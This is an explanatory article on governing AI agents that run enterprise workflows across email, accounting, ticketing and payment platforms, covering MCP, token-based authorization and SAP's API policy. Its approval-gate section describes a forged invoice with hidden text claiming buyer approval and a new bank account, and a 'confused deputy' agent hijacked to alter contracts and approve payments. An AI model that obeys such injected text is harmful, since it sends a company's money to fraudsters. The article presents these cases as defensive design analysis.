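# AI agents that run enterprise workflows across several platforms: infrastructure and governance

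## How an AI agent carries out a workflow across several business platforms

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions in software to reach a goal. Companies first used language models to draft and summarise text. Many now also let them take actions, such as opening a support ticket, changing a customer's address or preparing a payment. Agents act on platforms, which are business software systems that each have their own vendor, accounts, permissions and logs. Typical platforms include email, accounting, chat and ticketing systems, and a single task, such as paying a supplier, can involve all of them.

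Several platforms often hold a copy of the same fact. The price of an order may appear in an email, the accounting system and a chat message, and the copies may differ. The system of record for a fact is the platform whose copy the company treats as authoritative.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank compared ten products for building agents. The bank defines agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal for a user by working out and executing actions that "invoke other systems and change their state". Changing state raises the risk because an agent's wrong entry is already in the bank's records, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it.

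A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program around it supplies the goal, a list of available operations and the results so far. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request for a named operation, which other software carries out. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, divides each round of this exchange into five steps: the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant stored information, proposes an action, checks the proposal against rules and the tool's required format, and executes it. The outcome becomes input for the next round, and the loop runs until the agent reaches the goal, hits a limit on the number of rounds or needs a person.

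### Fixed automation and agents

Companies automated office work long before language models. In robotic process automation (RPA), a programmer writes every step in advance, and a software robot clicks and types through the screens of other programs as an employee would. The same input always produces the same steps, and a change in a screen's layout can break the robot. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, a paper of January 2026, defines the newer kind of system partly by the fact that rules or scripts don't fully determine its steps in advance. The AI company Anthropic makes a similar distinction in *Building effective agents*, using "workflow" for systems in which language models follow predefined code paths and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. In general use, a workflow is any multi-step piece of business work.

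A fixed program can compare an invoice with the purchase order, book it if the amounts agree, and otherwise put it on a list for a person to review. Sage Intacct, an accounting product, uses AI for the comparison but stops at about the same point. If an order gives a price of $5 and the invoice charges $8, the software flags the line, and a user corrects or posts it. An agent can go on to work out whom to ask about the mismatch, write the question and interpret the reply. A programmer could script those steps too, but would need a branch for every answer the buyer might give.

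This flexibility makes agents slower and more expensive than scripts. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) built a script and an agent to fetch breast-imaging reports from a laboratory's web portal. Both processed 69 patients twice, a week apart. The script made the right decision on 98.9% of the listed exams and the agent on 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The portal's interface was stable, so the experiment did not test how either one handles a changing interface, which is where scripts usually fail. The agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model much less capable than those of late 2026, so the accuracy gap is a poor guide to current agents. Part of the speed gap is likely to last because, unlike a script, an agent has to call a model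 repeatedly as it works.

In practice, companies combine fixed workflows with agents. UiPath, an automation vendor, recommends fixed workflows for high-volume processes with clear rules and agents for ambiguous tasks. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System*, a 2026 survey, found that many established automation platforms now offer ready-made blocks that call an agent. Most of the deployments Ali and colleagues saw were fixed workflows with some agentic steps, and they advise buyers to look for the least autonomy that reliably does the job. For invoices, ordinary code could do the matching and the model could handle only the mismatches.

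Microsoft already sells an agent for the first half of the work. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent watches a mailbox, extracts data from PDF invoices, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice in Business Central, the company's accounting and business-management software. It navigates Business Central's pages much as an employee would, and its steps "aren't hardcoded". The overview lists matching invoices to purchase orders as unsupported, though a Microsoft release plan scheduled a public preview of this feature for January 2026.

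### Access: interfaces, credentials and permissions

A business platform usually has both screens for people and an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs read or change its data. For example, an agent can request purchase order 4711 in a fixed format and receive the order as data. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, a paper from April 2026, compared agents that click through screens, agents with ready-made tools, and agents that write code to call APIs directly. The code-writing agents outperformed those that used tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

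Whatever the route, the platform must check what the caller is allowed to do. The caller usually proves this with an access token, a digital credential that lets whoever holds it use the platform within set limits, called the token's scope. The invoice agent's token might let it read and send mail in the invoices mailbox but give it no access to the finance director's. Some platforms accept a simpler credential, the API key. In *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that API keys give broad access without finer limits, and that anyone who obtains a key or an ordinary token can use it. People often leave both in configuration files and logs.

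Employees mostly sign in through an identity provider, the company's central sign-in service, which confirms their identity to the other platforms. An accounts clerk signs in once in the morning, and the accounting, chat and payment systems all rely on that sign-in to identify her. A company can also register agents with the identity provider. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a NIST project, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose building on the standards already used for employees, with OAuth for issuing tokens and OpenID Connect for conveying identity.

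An agent can hold its rights in two ways. With delegated access, it acts for a named person and within that person's rights, so an agent working for a clerk can see the invoices she can see. With a service account, which belongs to a program, its rights stay the same whoever starts the work. Microsoft's Payables Agent combines the two. According to Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent*, the agent has its own user account in Business Central, with permissions restricted to what invoice processing requires, but its background task runs in the context of the employee who activated it and uses that employee's access to the mailbox.

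Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read orders and post invoices, but not to delete orders or change a supplier's bank details. An administrator can determine which permissions a script needs by reading its code, but nobody has written down the steps an agent will take. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

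### The supplier invoice, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer has ordered pump parts for 11,400 euros, and the supplier emails an invoice for 12,400. The manufacturer's agent works on five platforms.

1. A new message in the invoices mailbox starts the run. The model decides to open the attachment, and a tool call reads that one message with a token that covers only this mailbox. The PDF is an invoice for 12,400 euros and cites order 4711. The email platform logs the access.

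2. The model decides to look up the order. A tool call fetches order 4711 from the accounting system through the agent's service account there, and the answer gives a price of 11,400 euros. The accounting system logs the lookup only if the company has switched on logging for reads as well as for changes.

3. The extra 1,000 euros could be freight, a price rise or a mistake. The model has no evidence for any of these, so it decides to open a ticket with both figures. The ticketing platform issues only an API key, and its log shows the new ticket under the name of that key.

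4. The order names the buyer who placed it. The model decides to ask her which price is right, and a tool call posts the question in chat through a service account. The run now pauses, perhaps for days. The chat platform keeps the question and her reply: the agreed price was 11,400, and the supplier has applied its new price list too early.

5. The model decides to request a corrected invoice and leaves the figure on the old one alone. A tool call sends the request with the mailbox token, and the email platform logs the message. The supplier returns an invoice for 11,400 euros.

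6. The model proposes to post the corrected invoice, which means entering it in the company's books. A policy check, a rule in software outside the model, compares the amount with the order and lets the tool call through. The agent's service account posts the invoice, and the accounting system logs the entry under that account.

7. The model chooses a payment date from the supplier's terms and takes the bank details from the supplier's record in the accounting system, ignoring any in the email. A tool call asks the payment platform to schedule 11,400 euros. Here the agent uses delegated access from the accounts clerk, and the platform holds the instruction until she approves it. The payment log records her name, and the agent's only if the platform has a place for it.

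### Approval gates and prompt injection

The clerk's decision in step 7 is an approval gate, where a workflow stops until a person accepts or rejects a proposed action. Looking up an order changes nothing, so it needs less checking than a payment, which may be impossible to recall. Xu describes agents that run low-risk actions with little checking but require more evidence or a person's consent before irreversible ones.

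The steps that need human approval depend on the product and its settings. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent never posts an invoice without human approval, and a person must also approve the creation of a supplier and the conversion of a draft into a purchase invoice. But according to the product's overview, whether a supervisor reviews the draft depends on the configuration and the agent's confidence. A customer would have to test its own installation to know. The system blocks any new supplier record until a person releases it, because many companies confirm a supplier's bank account by phoning its finance department.

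An approval step works only if the person approving pays attention. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who face too many requests click "allow" to keep the work moving. If a clerk sees only payments, with the order, the invoice and the buyer's reply side by side, she can judge each one. She would soon stop reading if she also had to approve every lookup and ticket.

An attacker can also use the invoice itself. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or web page that a model treats as an instruction although its user did not give it. A forged invoice might contain a line in white type stating that the buyer has already agreed to 12,400 euros and that the supplier has a new bank account. The model reads the company's instructions and the supplier's text through the same channel, so it may act on both. Narrow permissions limit the damage. If the agent's account cannot edit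 bank details, the hidden line cannot change them. The line could still lead the agent to skip the question to the buyer, because the workflow leaves that decision to the model. The policy check in step 6 would then catch the wrong amount, because it compares two numbers without relying on the model.

Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes a worse scenario, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems and never reviews it. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow then uses the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that misuses its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The logs look normal because every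 action came from an account that had permission. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out step 7. Microsoft's advice for its own product is milder. It suggests using a mailbox address that suppliers never see, so that an employee looks at each invoice before forwarding it to the agent.

### What changes when the work crosses platforms

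If the whole process had stayed inside the accounting system, one administrator could have set the permissions and one log would have shown the result. Instead, each of the five platforms has its own permission system. The email platform grants rights by mailbox, the accounting system grants them by page and field, the payment platform may set limits in euros, and the ticketing key gives access to everything in the ticketing system. None of these systems is an obvious place to set a company rule such as "the agent may accept differences of up to 50 euros".

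The record of who authorized an action also doesn't pass from one platform to the next. The buyer settled the price by replying in chat, but the payment platform receives only a request with the clerk's token, which doesn't show that a model chose the payment or that a buyer confirmed the amount. OAuth extensions let an agent obtain a token to act on a user's behalf instead of impersonating the user. Yet *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review, found no widely deployed token format with a verifiable chain of delegation, which is a proof of who passed authority to whom. NIST's cybersecurity centre is still collecting comments on its project in this area, which the project's page now calls *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence" and replaces the "AI" used in the earlier paper).

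Records may conflict across platforms. A supplier can have a trading name in its emails, a number in the accounting system and a slightly different legal name at the bank. Salesforce, which sells software for building agents, lists the lack of a shared meaning for data as one of the main obstacles to using agents across separate applications. Naming a system of record helps only while the data in that system is correct. If the buyer had replied that she had agreed by phone to 12,400 euros, the order in the accounting system would have been out of date, and someone authorised to amend it would have had to do so before the agent could continue.

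The platforms also have no shared transaction. Within one database, a program can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does, but it cannot do this across an accounting system and a payment service from different vendors. If the connection drops in step 7, the books contain the invoice, the ticket is still open, and the agent cannot tell whether the payment platform accepted the instruction. Recovering from this takes careful retries and sometimes reversing entries. Salesforce assigns that work to a separate layer of software above the individual platforms, as part of an architecture it expects companies to need over the next three to five years.

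The evidence is just as scattered. Microsoft's agent produces a timeline of its steps, from the arrival of the email to the draft, but it covers only the work done in that product. Microsoft keeps the prompts and the model's responses for 20 days, for support cases. An auditor who asks a year later why the company paid this invoice needs an audit trail, which is a set of records that lets a third party reconstruct who did what, when and with whose authority. For the pump parts, that means joining entries from five platforms with the agent's own record of its tool calls. This is much easier if the agent wrote the ticket number into the chat message, the invoice entry and the payment reference.

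### Four questions about any agent

The same four questions apply to a working product, a security breach and an accident:

- What could the agent reach? The answer includes every operation its credentials permitted, even those the task never called for.
- On whose authority did it act? It may have acted for a named employee, for the company through a service account, or in effect for an outsider whose text it obeyed.
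- What could stop or undo its actions? Gates, policy checks and the withdrawal of a credential work beforehand or midway; afterwards there are only backups, reversals and the goodwill of whoever received the money.
- What record remained? A log may show that an account made a change and still leave open whether a person or a model chose it, and why.

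## Model Context Protocol: connecting agents to platforms and granting them access

The invoice agent in the example worked on five platforms, each with its own API. Before MCP, a developer connected an AI application to a platform by writing a connector, a program that translates between the two. A company with four AI applications and five platforms could need 4 × 5 = 20 connectors, and in general m applications and n platforms need up to m × n. With a shared protocol, each application needs one client, which sends requests in the standard format, and each platform needs one MCP server, the program that offers the platform's tools. The total falls to m + n, or nine programs for the same company.

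The formula shows no saving for a company with a single application, since five connectors become one client and five servers. The benefit comes from reuse, because an accounting vendor can write one server for all its customers, whose AI applications already include a client. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and donated it in 2025 to that foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation.

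MCP standardises the form of a request but not its meaning. One accounting system may offer a tool for "bills" and another a tool for "vendor invoices", with different fields. Programmers used to handle such differences in the connector's code. With MCP, the model handles them by reading each tool's description, so a vague description can lead to a wrong call.

### One request, from tool discovery to result

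In step 2 of the invoice example, the agent looks up order 4711 in the accounting system. Over MCP, the lookup runs as follows.

1. The client asks the accounting system's MCP server for its list of tools. The server returns a name, a description and an input format for each. One entry might be `get_purchase_order`, which requires an order number. The reply also gives the time for which the client may reuse the list.

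2. The AI application places the descriptions in the model's context, alongside the invoice and the company's instructions. The model responds with a tool call for `get_purchase_order`.

3. The client sends the call to the server with an access token. In abridged form, the request looks like this:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_purchase_order

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_purchase_order",
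            "arguments": {"order_number": "4711"}}}
```

4. The server checks the token. In the Agentic AI Foundation's account of the division of work, a separate authorization server issues tokens, while the MCP server confirms that a token is meant for it, enforces the token's scope and applies any rules of its own.

5. The server fetches the order through the accounting system's ordinary API and returns the price of 11,400 euros. The client passes the result to the model.

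The server's operator writes the tool descriptions, so a malicious operator could use one for prompt injection before the agent calls any tool. Descriptions can also include annotations, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog presents as hints about whether a tool only reads data, can destroy it, or can safely run twice. An application can use these hints to decide when to ask a person for approval, but they come from the server and are only as reliable as its operator.

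While MCP connects an agent to tools, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Google published A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes a description of its skills, and another agent can send it a task, follow the progress and receive the result without seeing the first agent's tools or instructions. For example, the manufacturer's agent could ask the supplier's agent for a corrected invoice, but would not see which of the supplier's systems that agent used.

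### How widely companies use MCP

The published adoption figures come mainly from the protocol's own backers. On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers. The Python and TypeScript SDKs had each passed a billion total downloads. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reports over 400 million monthly downloads, four times the level at the start of the year, and more than 950 servers in the connector directory for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant.

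Downloads are a weak measure of business use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. A figure from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, is closer to actual work. Austin Parker, the company's director of AI strategy, said in a statement published with the maintainers' announcement that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its platform each month. Honeycomb's customers are software engineers, who took up agents early, so the share is probably lower on an accounting platform.

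### The revision of 28 July 2026

A busy MCP server runs as several identical copies, called instances, and a load balancer sends each request to one of them. The previous version of MCP, from November 2025, was poorly suited to this arrangement. According to the release candidate notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client and server first exchanged protocol versions and capabilities. The server then returned a session ID that the client had to include in every later request. Only the instance that had issued the ID held the details of the session.

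The load balancer therefore had to keep sending each client to the same instance. If 50 agents began long sessions on one instance, they stayed there even while other instances were idle, and a crash of that instance ended all 50 sessions. Operators could avoid this by storing session details in a database that every instance could read, but then they had to run another system. According to *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026), the greeting was mandatory, but each server's developer could choose whether to use sessions. Servers without sessions had trouble with some features. Supabase, a database company, ran its server without sessions, so it could not easily add questions to the user.

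The July revision makes the protocol stateless, so a server can process each message without relying on earlier ones. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so the lookup of order 4711 can go to one server instance and the posting of the invoice to another.

Some work still has to continue from one call to the next. If the agent creates a draft invoice and then adds lines to it, the later calls must identify that draft. Under the new design, the tool that creates the draft returns an identifier, and the model includes it in later calls. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and use it across several tools, though they published no measurements. However, a model can supply the identifier of the wrong draft. A well-designed server would check on every call that the token's owner has permission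 to change that draft.

The revision also changes how a server requests input in the middle of a call. Previously, the server needed a connection that stayed open. Now it returns a reply marked as needing input, with a question such as "Delete 3 files?", and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. A server may request input only while it is processing a client's request, so an employee should never receive a question unrelated to something she or her agent started. Supabase plans to use this feature to request confirmation of the cost of a new project or of a query that would delete data.

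That gives MCP a basic approval step, with two weaknesses. The server's developer decides which tools require confirmation. The server receives only an answer from the client, with no proof that a person gave it. A company that relies on these confirmation requests has to check that its AI application shows them to a person.

Two smaller changes help companies supervise their agents. The tool's name now appears in a header, the part of a request that network equipment can read without opening the body. A company can therefore route its agents' traffic through a gateway that blocks every call to `schedule_payment`. The amount is still in the body, so the gateway must read the body to enforce a rule such as "no payments above 10,000 euros". MCP servers must reject a request if the header and the body disagree, which prevents an agent from passing off a payment as a lookup.

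The revision also standardizes the names of the labels that link log entries for the same piece of work. An operator can follow a tool call from the AI application through the MCP server to the systems behind it, if each of them records the labels. This would help an auditor connect the records of the five platforms in the invoice example. MCP doesn't collect or store those records. The maintainers are phasing out its logging feature and refer developers to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring data.

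The new version is incompatible with the old one in several places, and developers have to rewrite servers that depend on session IDs. The maintainers gave developers ten weeks to test the release candidate and promised at least twelve months' notice before removing any feature.

### Tasks: jobs that outlast a connection

Many business steps take longer than a network connection stays open. An import of 3,000 invoices may run for an hour, and an approval may take days. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional MCP extension for such jobs. The client calls a tool as usual, and the server decides whether the job is long enough to become a task. If so, the server stores the task and returns a task ID instead of a result. The client then checks the task's status at intervals.

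A task can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. If the import needs a decision, for example about a supplier it cannot match, the task changes to waiting for input and its next status report contains the question. The client sends the answer and the import continues. If the client has saved the task number, it can crash and restart without losing the task.

Three details matter to a company that depends on these reports:

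- "Completed" includes calls in which the tool itself reported an error, for instance because the accounting period had closed. An agent has to read the result as well as the status.
- Cancellation is a request. The server must acknowledge it but has no duty to stop the work, and the job may finish anyway.
- The server creates the task before it sends the task number. If the connection drops at that moment, the job runs while the client has no number to ask about.

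The July revision removed the command that listed all of a client's tasks, because without sessions a server could not safely limit the list to the right client. An agent that has lost a task's number therefore can't use the protocol to find the task. It may call the tool again and, unless the tool detects the repeat, start a second import or make the same payment twice.

### Tighter authorization

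An AI application that uses MCP may use a dozen authorization servers, one for each platform. When an employee consents to a connection, the platform's authorization server sends the application a one-time code, which the application exchanges for a token. In a mix-up attack, a malicious authorization server causes the application to send it a code issued by a legitimate server, and the attacker can then try to exchange that code for a token. The risk grows with the number of authorization servers the application uses.

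According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision requires clients to check the issuer's name, if the response includes one, before they use the code. The revision only recommends that authorization servers include their name. The maintainers expect a future version to make clients reject responses without the name, but until then the protection depends on whether each platform's server includes it.

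A second change ties an application's own credentials to the authorization server that issued them, so an application can't use the accounting platform's credentials on the chat platform. The revision also starts to phase out the method that lets an application register itself with a new server on first contact. Instead, an application publishes a document about itself at a fixed web address, where any authorization server can look it up. A platform that is new to the application can then identify it by the same name that other platforms use.

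### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

None of these changes reduces the number of times employees have to give consent. In MCP's standard arrangement, each employee connects each server by signing in to the platform and clicking "allow" on a consent screen. With 500 employees and 12 servers, that makes 6,000 approvals, or 50 hours of working time at half a minute each. Each new server adds 500 approvals, and each new employee adds 12.

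The approvals are also hard to supervise. The identity provider is not involved in a direct connection between two applications, so the company has no central list of what its employees have allowed. An employee may connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. When an employee leaves, somebody has to find and withdraw the permissions she granted on up to 12 platforms.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (18 June 2026) announced the stable release of an extension that moves the decision to the identity provider. An administrator enables each server once and chooses which groups of employees may use it. For the company above, 12 central decisions replace 6,000 individual ones, and employees sign in as they already do.

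The mechanism comes from a proposed internet standard, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026). It uses a short signed statement, the ID-JAG, in which the identity provider vouches for a user to one platform. In step 7 of the invoice example, the agent schedules a payment using access delegated by the accounts clerk. If the payment platform supported the extension, the agent would get that access in five steps.

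1. **Sign-in.** The clerk signs in to the AI application through the company's identity provider. The application receives proof of her identity and usually a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential with which it can ask the identity provider for new proof later.

2. **Policy decision.** The application asks the identity provider for an assertion addressed to the payment platform and lists the scopes it wants. The identity provider compares the request with the administrator's policy. It can refuse, grant fewer scopes, or require the clerk to sign in again by a stronger method.

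3. **Assertion.** If the policy allows the connection, the identity provider signs an ID-JAG and returns it to the application. In the draft's example, it is valid for 300 seconds.

4. **Exchange.** The application presents the ID-JAG to the payment platform's authorization server and proves its own identity. The authorization server checks the assertion, finds the clerk's account and issues an access token. The draft's example token lasts 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours.

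5. **Call.** The application sends the tool call to the payment platform's MCP server with the access token, as in any other MCP request.

The main fields of the clerk's assertion would look like this:

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's identity provider, which signed the assertion |
| `sub` | The clerk |
| `aud` | The payment platform's authorization server, the only one that may accept it |
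| `client_id` | The AI application, under the name by which the payment platform knows it |
| `scope` | The operations granted, such as reading and scheduling payments |
| `exp` | The time at which the assertion expires |

The platform keeps control of its own tokens. Atlassian, which makes project-management software and has built the extension into its MCP server, checks each assertion and then applies its own rules, so it can narrow the scopes or refuse the user even after the identity provider has approved access. Its engineers found it hard to match people across systems, because an identity provider may identify an employee by an email address, an internal number or an older type of user name. Atlassian accepts an assertion only if it contains a verified identity that matches an Atlassian account.

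The extension's specification is stable, but its use is still new. At launch, Okta was the only identity provider that supported it. Two applications did, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, along with seven platforms on the server side: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. None of the seven is an accounting or payment system. Anthropic's version launched as a beta and Atlassian's as a private beta. The underlying standard is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. A community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) has proposed a public test of whether products from different vendors work together.

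### What the identity provider decides

The identity provider decides which employee may use which server, through which application and with which scopes. This matches the original aim of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal behind the extension, which was to give administrators visibility and control over the MCP servers used in their organisation. Vendors decide separately whether to allow outside agents on their platforms at all, as SAP's API policy illustrates.

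The identity provider decides whether to grant access before the agent has chosen what to do, without evaluating individual actions. The resulting token covers every call within its scope. If the clerk's token allows scheduling payments, it allows the correct payment of 11,400 euros, but also one of 12,400 euros to a fraudster's account. The draft allows finer limits, because an assertion can contain structured details besides scopes, such as permission only to read messages. A company could in principle use these details to cap payments, if its identity provider and the payment platform agreed on what the field means. But the cap would apply to all payments alike, and no field could establish whether the buyer had really confirmed the price. That requires checking the order and the invoice at the time of the call.

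The assertion identifies the clerk and the AI application, but the draft doesn't define how to identify an agent acting within that application. It reserves an optional field for this purpose and leaves the rules to later extensions. If the clerk runs one agent for invoices and another for travel expenses in the same application, the payment platform may be unable to tell them apart. The draft's designers warn that a careless extension could let an application combine a valid user's credential with that of an unrelated agent and so overstate the agent's authority. Products such as Microsoft Agent 365 instead give agents identities of their own.

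The arrangement does not cover several kinds of access. The invoice agent uses service accounts for the accounting and chat systems, with no employee signed in. For such background work, Model Context Protocol has a separate extension that lets a program authenticate as itself. Both extensions are optional, and a client has to support them explicitly. The ticketing platform in the example issues only an API key, which never passes through the identity provider. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* also excludes servers that require no sign-in, because they don't use tokens.

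Employees may still be able to connect a server individually. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a setting that lets administrators require a connector to connect only through the identity provider. A company that leaves this setting off may have private connections alongside its central policy.

### What happens when the company withdraws access

If the clerk leaves the company and an administrator disables her account at 10:00, the identity provider can refuse to sign new assertions for her from then on. It must check that a refresh token is still valid before accepting it, so the application can't keep renewing her access in the background. The same applies if she moves to another department and her new group has no right to schedule payments.

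The exchange has no step in which the company's identity provider cancels an access token that the payment platform has already issued. The platform's MCP server checks tokens against the platform's own authorization server and has no direct link to the identity provider. With the lifetimes in the draft's examples, an assertion signed at 9:59 stays valid until 10:04, and the application can exchange it at the last moment for a token that works until 10:04 the next morning. The clerk's agent could then schedule payments for a full day after her departure.

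Shorter token lifetimes narrow the gap. If the payment platform issued tokens for one hour, the last one would expire at 11:04. Anthropic gives this as a reason to shorten lifetimes, because the application renews tokens without involving the employee. If all 500 employees used all 12 servers throughout an eight-hour day, hourly tokens would require up to 48,000 exchanges a day, compared with 6,000 for 24-hour tokens. Computers can handle that easily, but shorter lifetimes make the company more dependent on its identity provider. If the provider failed for two hours, agents with hourly tokens would stop working on every platform.

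According to Anthropic, the platform determines how long an access token lasts, and the company's identity provider determines how long the assertion lasts. A company with 12 platforms may therefore have 12 different delays between disabling an account and the end of its access. To cut off a former employee immediately, an administrator still has to disable her account or cancel her tokens on each platform, unless separate software does so.

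Anthropic also advises developers to treat the identity provider's refresh token as long-lived for now, and expects administrators to be able to control its lifetime later. The token needs protection because it can be used to obtain new assertions for every server the employee may use. The draft requires the identity provider to accept the token only from the application that received it, so a thief would also need that application's credentials.

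Work already in progress may continue after the last token has expired. If the clerk's agent started a large batch of payments as a task at 9:55, the payment platform may continue processing it. By then the client may no longer have a valid token to request cancellation, and the server isn't required to stop a task even when the client requests it.

The records of such an incident would be split between two logs. The identity provider's log would show when it approved the clerk's access to the payment platform and when the administrator disabled her account. The maintainers describe this log as a single audit trail across every connector, which is accurate for access decisions, but the payments would appear only in the payment platform's log, under the clerk's name.

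## SAP's API policy: who decides which agents may use a platform

A platform's vendor can forbid an agent to use the platform even if a company has given the agent a valid token. The German software company SAP did this in its API policy in April 2026. Companies use SAP's main product, enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, to keep their accounts and manage purchase orders, stock and payroll, so an SAP system is often the system of record. If the manufacturer in the invoice example kept its books in SAP, the policy would cover step 2, where the agent looks up order 4711, and step 6, where it posts the corrected invoice.

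### What the policy prohibits

SAP's API Policy (2026) defines published APIs as those SAP lists in an online catalogue, the SAP Business Accelerator Hub, or identifies in a product's documentation. Customers may use published APIs for the purposes the documentation describes, and must check that every API they call is published. They may not use SAP's other interfaces unless the documentation or SAP itself permits it.

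Clause 2.2.2 restricts even the published APIs. Customers may not connect them to generative, semi-autonomous or autonomous AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes SAP has endorsed. The clause also prohibits large-scale copying of data outside those routes.

The rule therefore depends on how a program came to make a call. A script that fetches the purchase order whenever an invoice arrives is an ordinary integration. If a model fetches the same order through the same API as one step of a longer run, the request breaches the policy. Mixed systems are harder to classify, because the policy doesn't define "semi-autonomous" or state how many calls make a sequence. A customer whose model only reads the PDF, while ordinary code makes every call, can't tell from the text whether the clause applies.

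SAP may monitor how customers use the APIs and slow, suspend or end access if they breach the policy. The policy also forbids workarounds through proxies, gateways, custom code or impersonation.

### When enforcement began

SAP gives 27 April as the policy's publication date in slides for a customer webinar on 30 June. Gartner's *First Take* (2026), dated 24 April, already described a 22 April policy that took effect immediately.

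According to ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), a user group's report on the webinar, SAP released a security patch on 9 June, the date that Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* gave for the start of enforcement. The patch has little to do with agents. It blocks ODP-RFC, an internal interface that some customers used to copy SAP data in bulk to other systems. Customers can suspend the patch until 31 December 2026 while they move to another method.

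No equivalent patch exists for agents. According to the webinar slides, there will be "no automatic blocks", and any restriction will follow a discussion with the customer. A published API may therefore still answer calls from an agent with valid credentials, even though the policy prohibits those calls.

### SAP's case: load, security and the data model

SAP's older APIs serve programs that make predictable requests, such as fetching one sales order. Christof Momm, a lead software architect at SAP, said in the webinar that agents with too little context often work by trial and error, so they make many more calls. In some products the load grew so sharply that SAP throttled certain customers to keep them from slowing the system for others.

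In a sponsored article, Anirban Majumdar, head of the chief technology officer's office at SAP, gives an example of the waste. An agent asked for an employee's manager and then went through the list of peers. The query used 565,000 tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, with a standard MCP connection and 80,000 with one designed around SAP's data. The cost fell from $1.70 to $0.24, which would save $1,460 a day at 1,000 such queries daily.

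These figures make a good case for better tools, but any vendor could supply those tools. Load also depends on the number of calls, which a rate limit can control regardless of who makes them. Clause 2.2.2 prohibits an agent that looks up ten orders a day but permits a script that looks up thousands within its limits. The argument about shared systems is even weaker for customers who run SAP on their own servers, because their agents don't slow down anyone else.

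On security, Majumdar points to a supply-chain attack that, in the week the policy appeared, compromised software packages used with SAP. Many companies connect agents through MCP servers written by volunteers, and a compromised server could misuse whatever access the agent has. Majumdar also cites research in which most of the MCP installations examined either used long-lived credentials or had identifiable security flaws. A vendor has good reason to set minimum standards for such connections, but those standards need not depend on whose agent is connecting.

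Majumdar's remaining argument is about intellectual property. An agent that follows an order through delivery, billing and the ledger also learns the structure SAP has developed for these processes over five decades. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, made the same distinction to investors, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. He promised not to charge customers for access to their own data, but wanted to protect "the IP, the domain knowhow sitting in our ERP". Unlike load and security, protecting intellectual property is a reason to treat outside agents differently from SAP's own.

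### What customers and analysts object to

The German-speaking SAP user group, DSAG, replied within days. In *New SAP API Policy* (2026), the group accepts the security concerns as legitimate but finds the restrictions broader than the technology seems to require. It makes demands about contracts, existing connections, time and money.

The contractual complaint is that the policy refers to an online catalogue and product documentation, neither of which has a clear status in customers' contracts. If SAP removes an API from the catalogue, a permitted connection could become prohibited even if the customer changes nothing. DSAG wants SAP to rule out unilateral and retroactive changes. At the webinar, a participant pointed out that the policy is stricter than the answers in SAP's FAQ. SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the FAQ explains how to work within it. That leaves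 the customer relying on a document that, according to SAP (2026), "may be updated from time to time".

DSAG also asked SAP to write protection for existing connections into the policy. SAP says in its slides that connections using documented APIs for their intended purpose should not be affected, and that the policy doesn't retroactively invalidate every use of unpublished APIs. Neither assurance appears in the policy. DSAG understood that the policy would at first apply mainly to new customers and contracts, but it was still unclear how it would apply to renewals. Gartner, by contrast, told its clients to audit their connections urgently.

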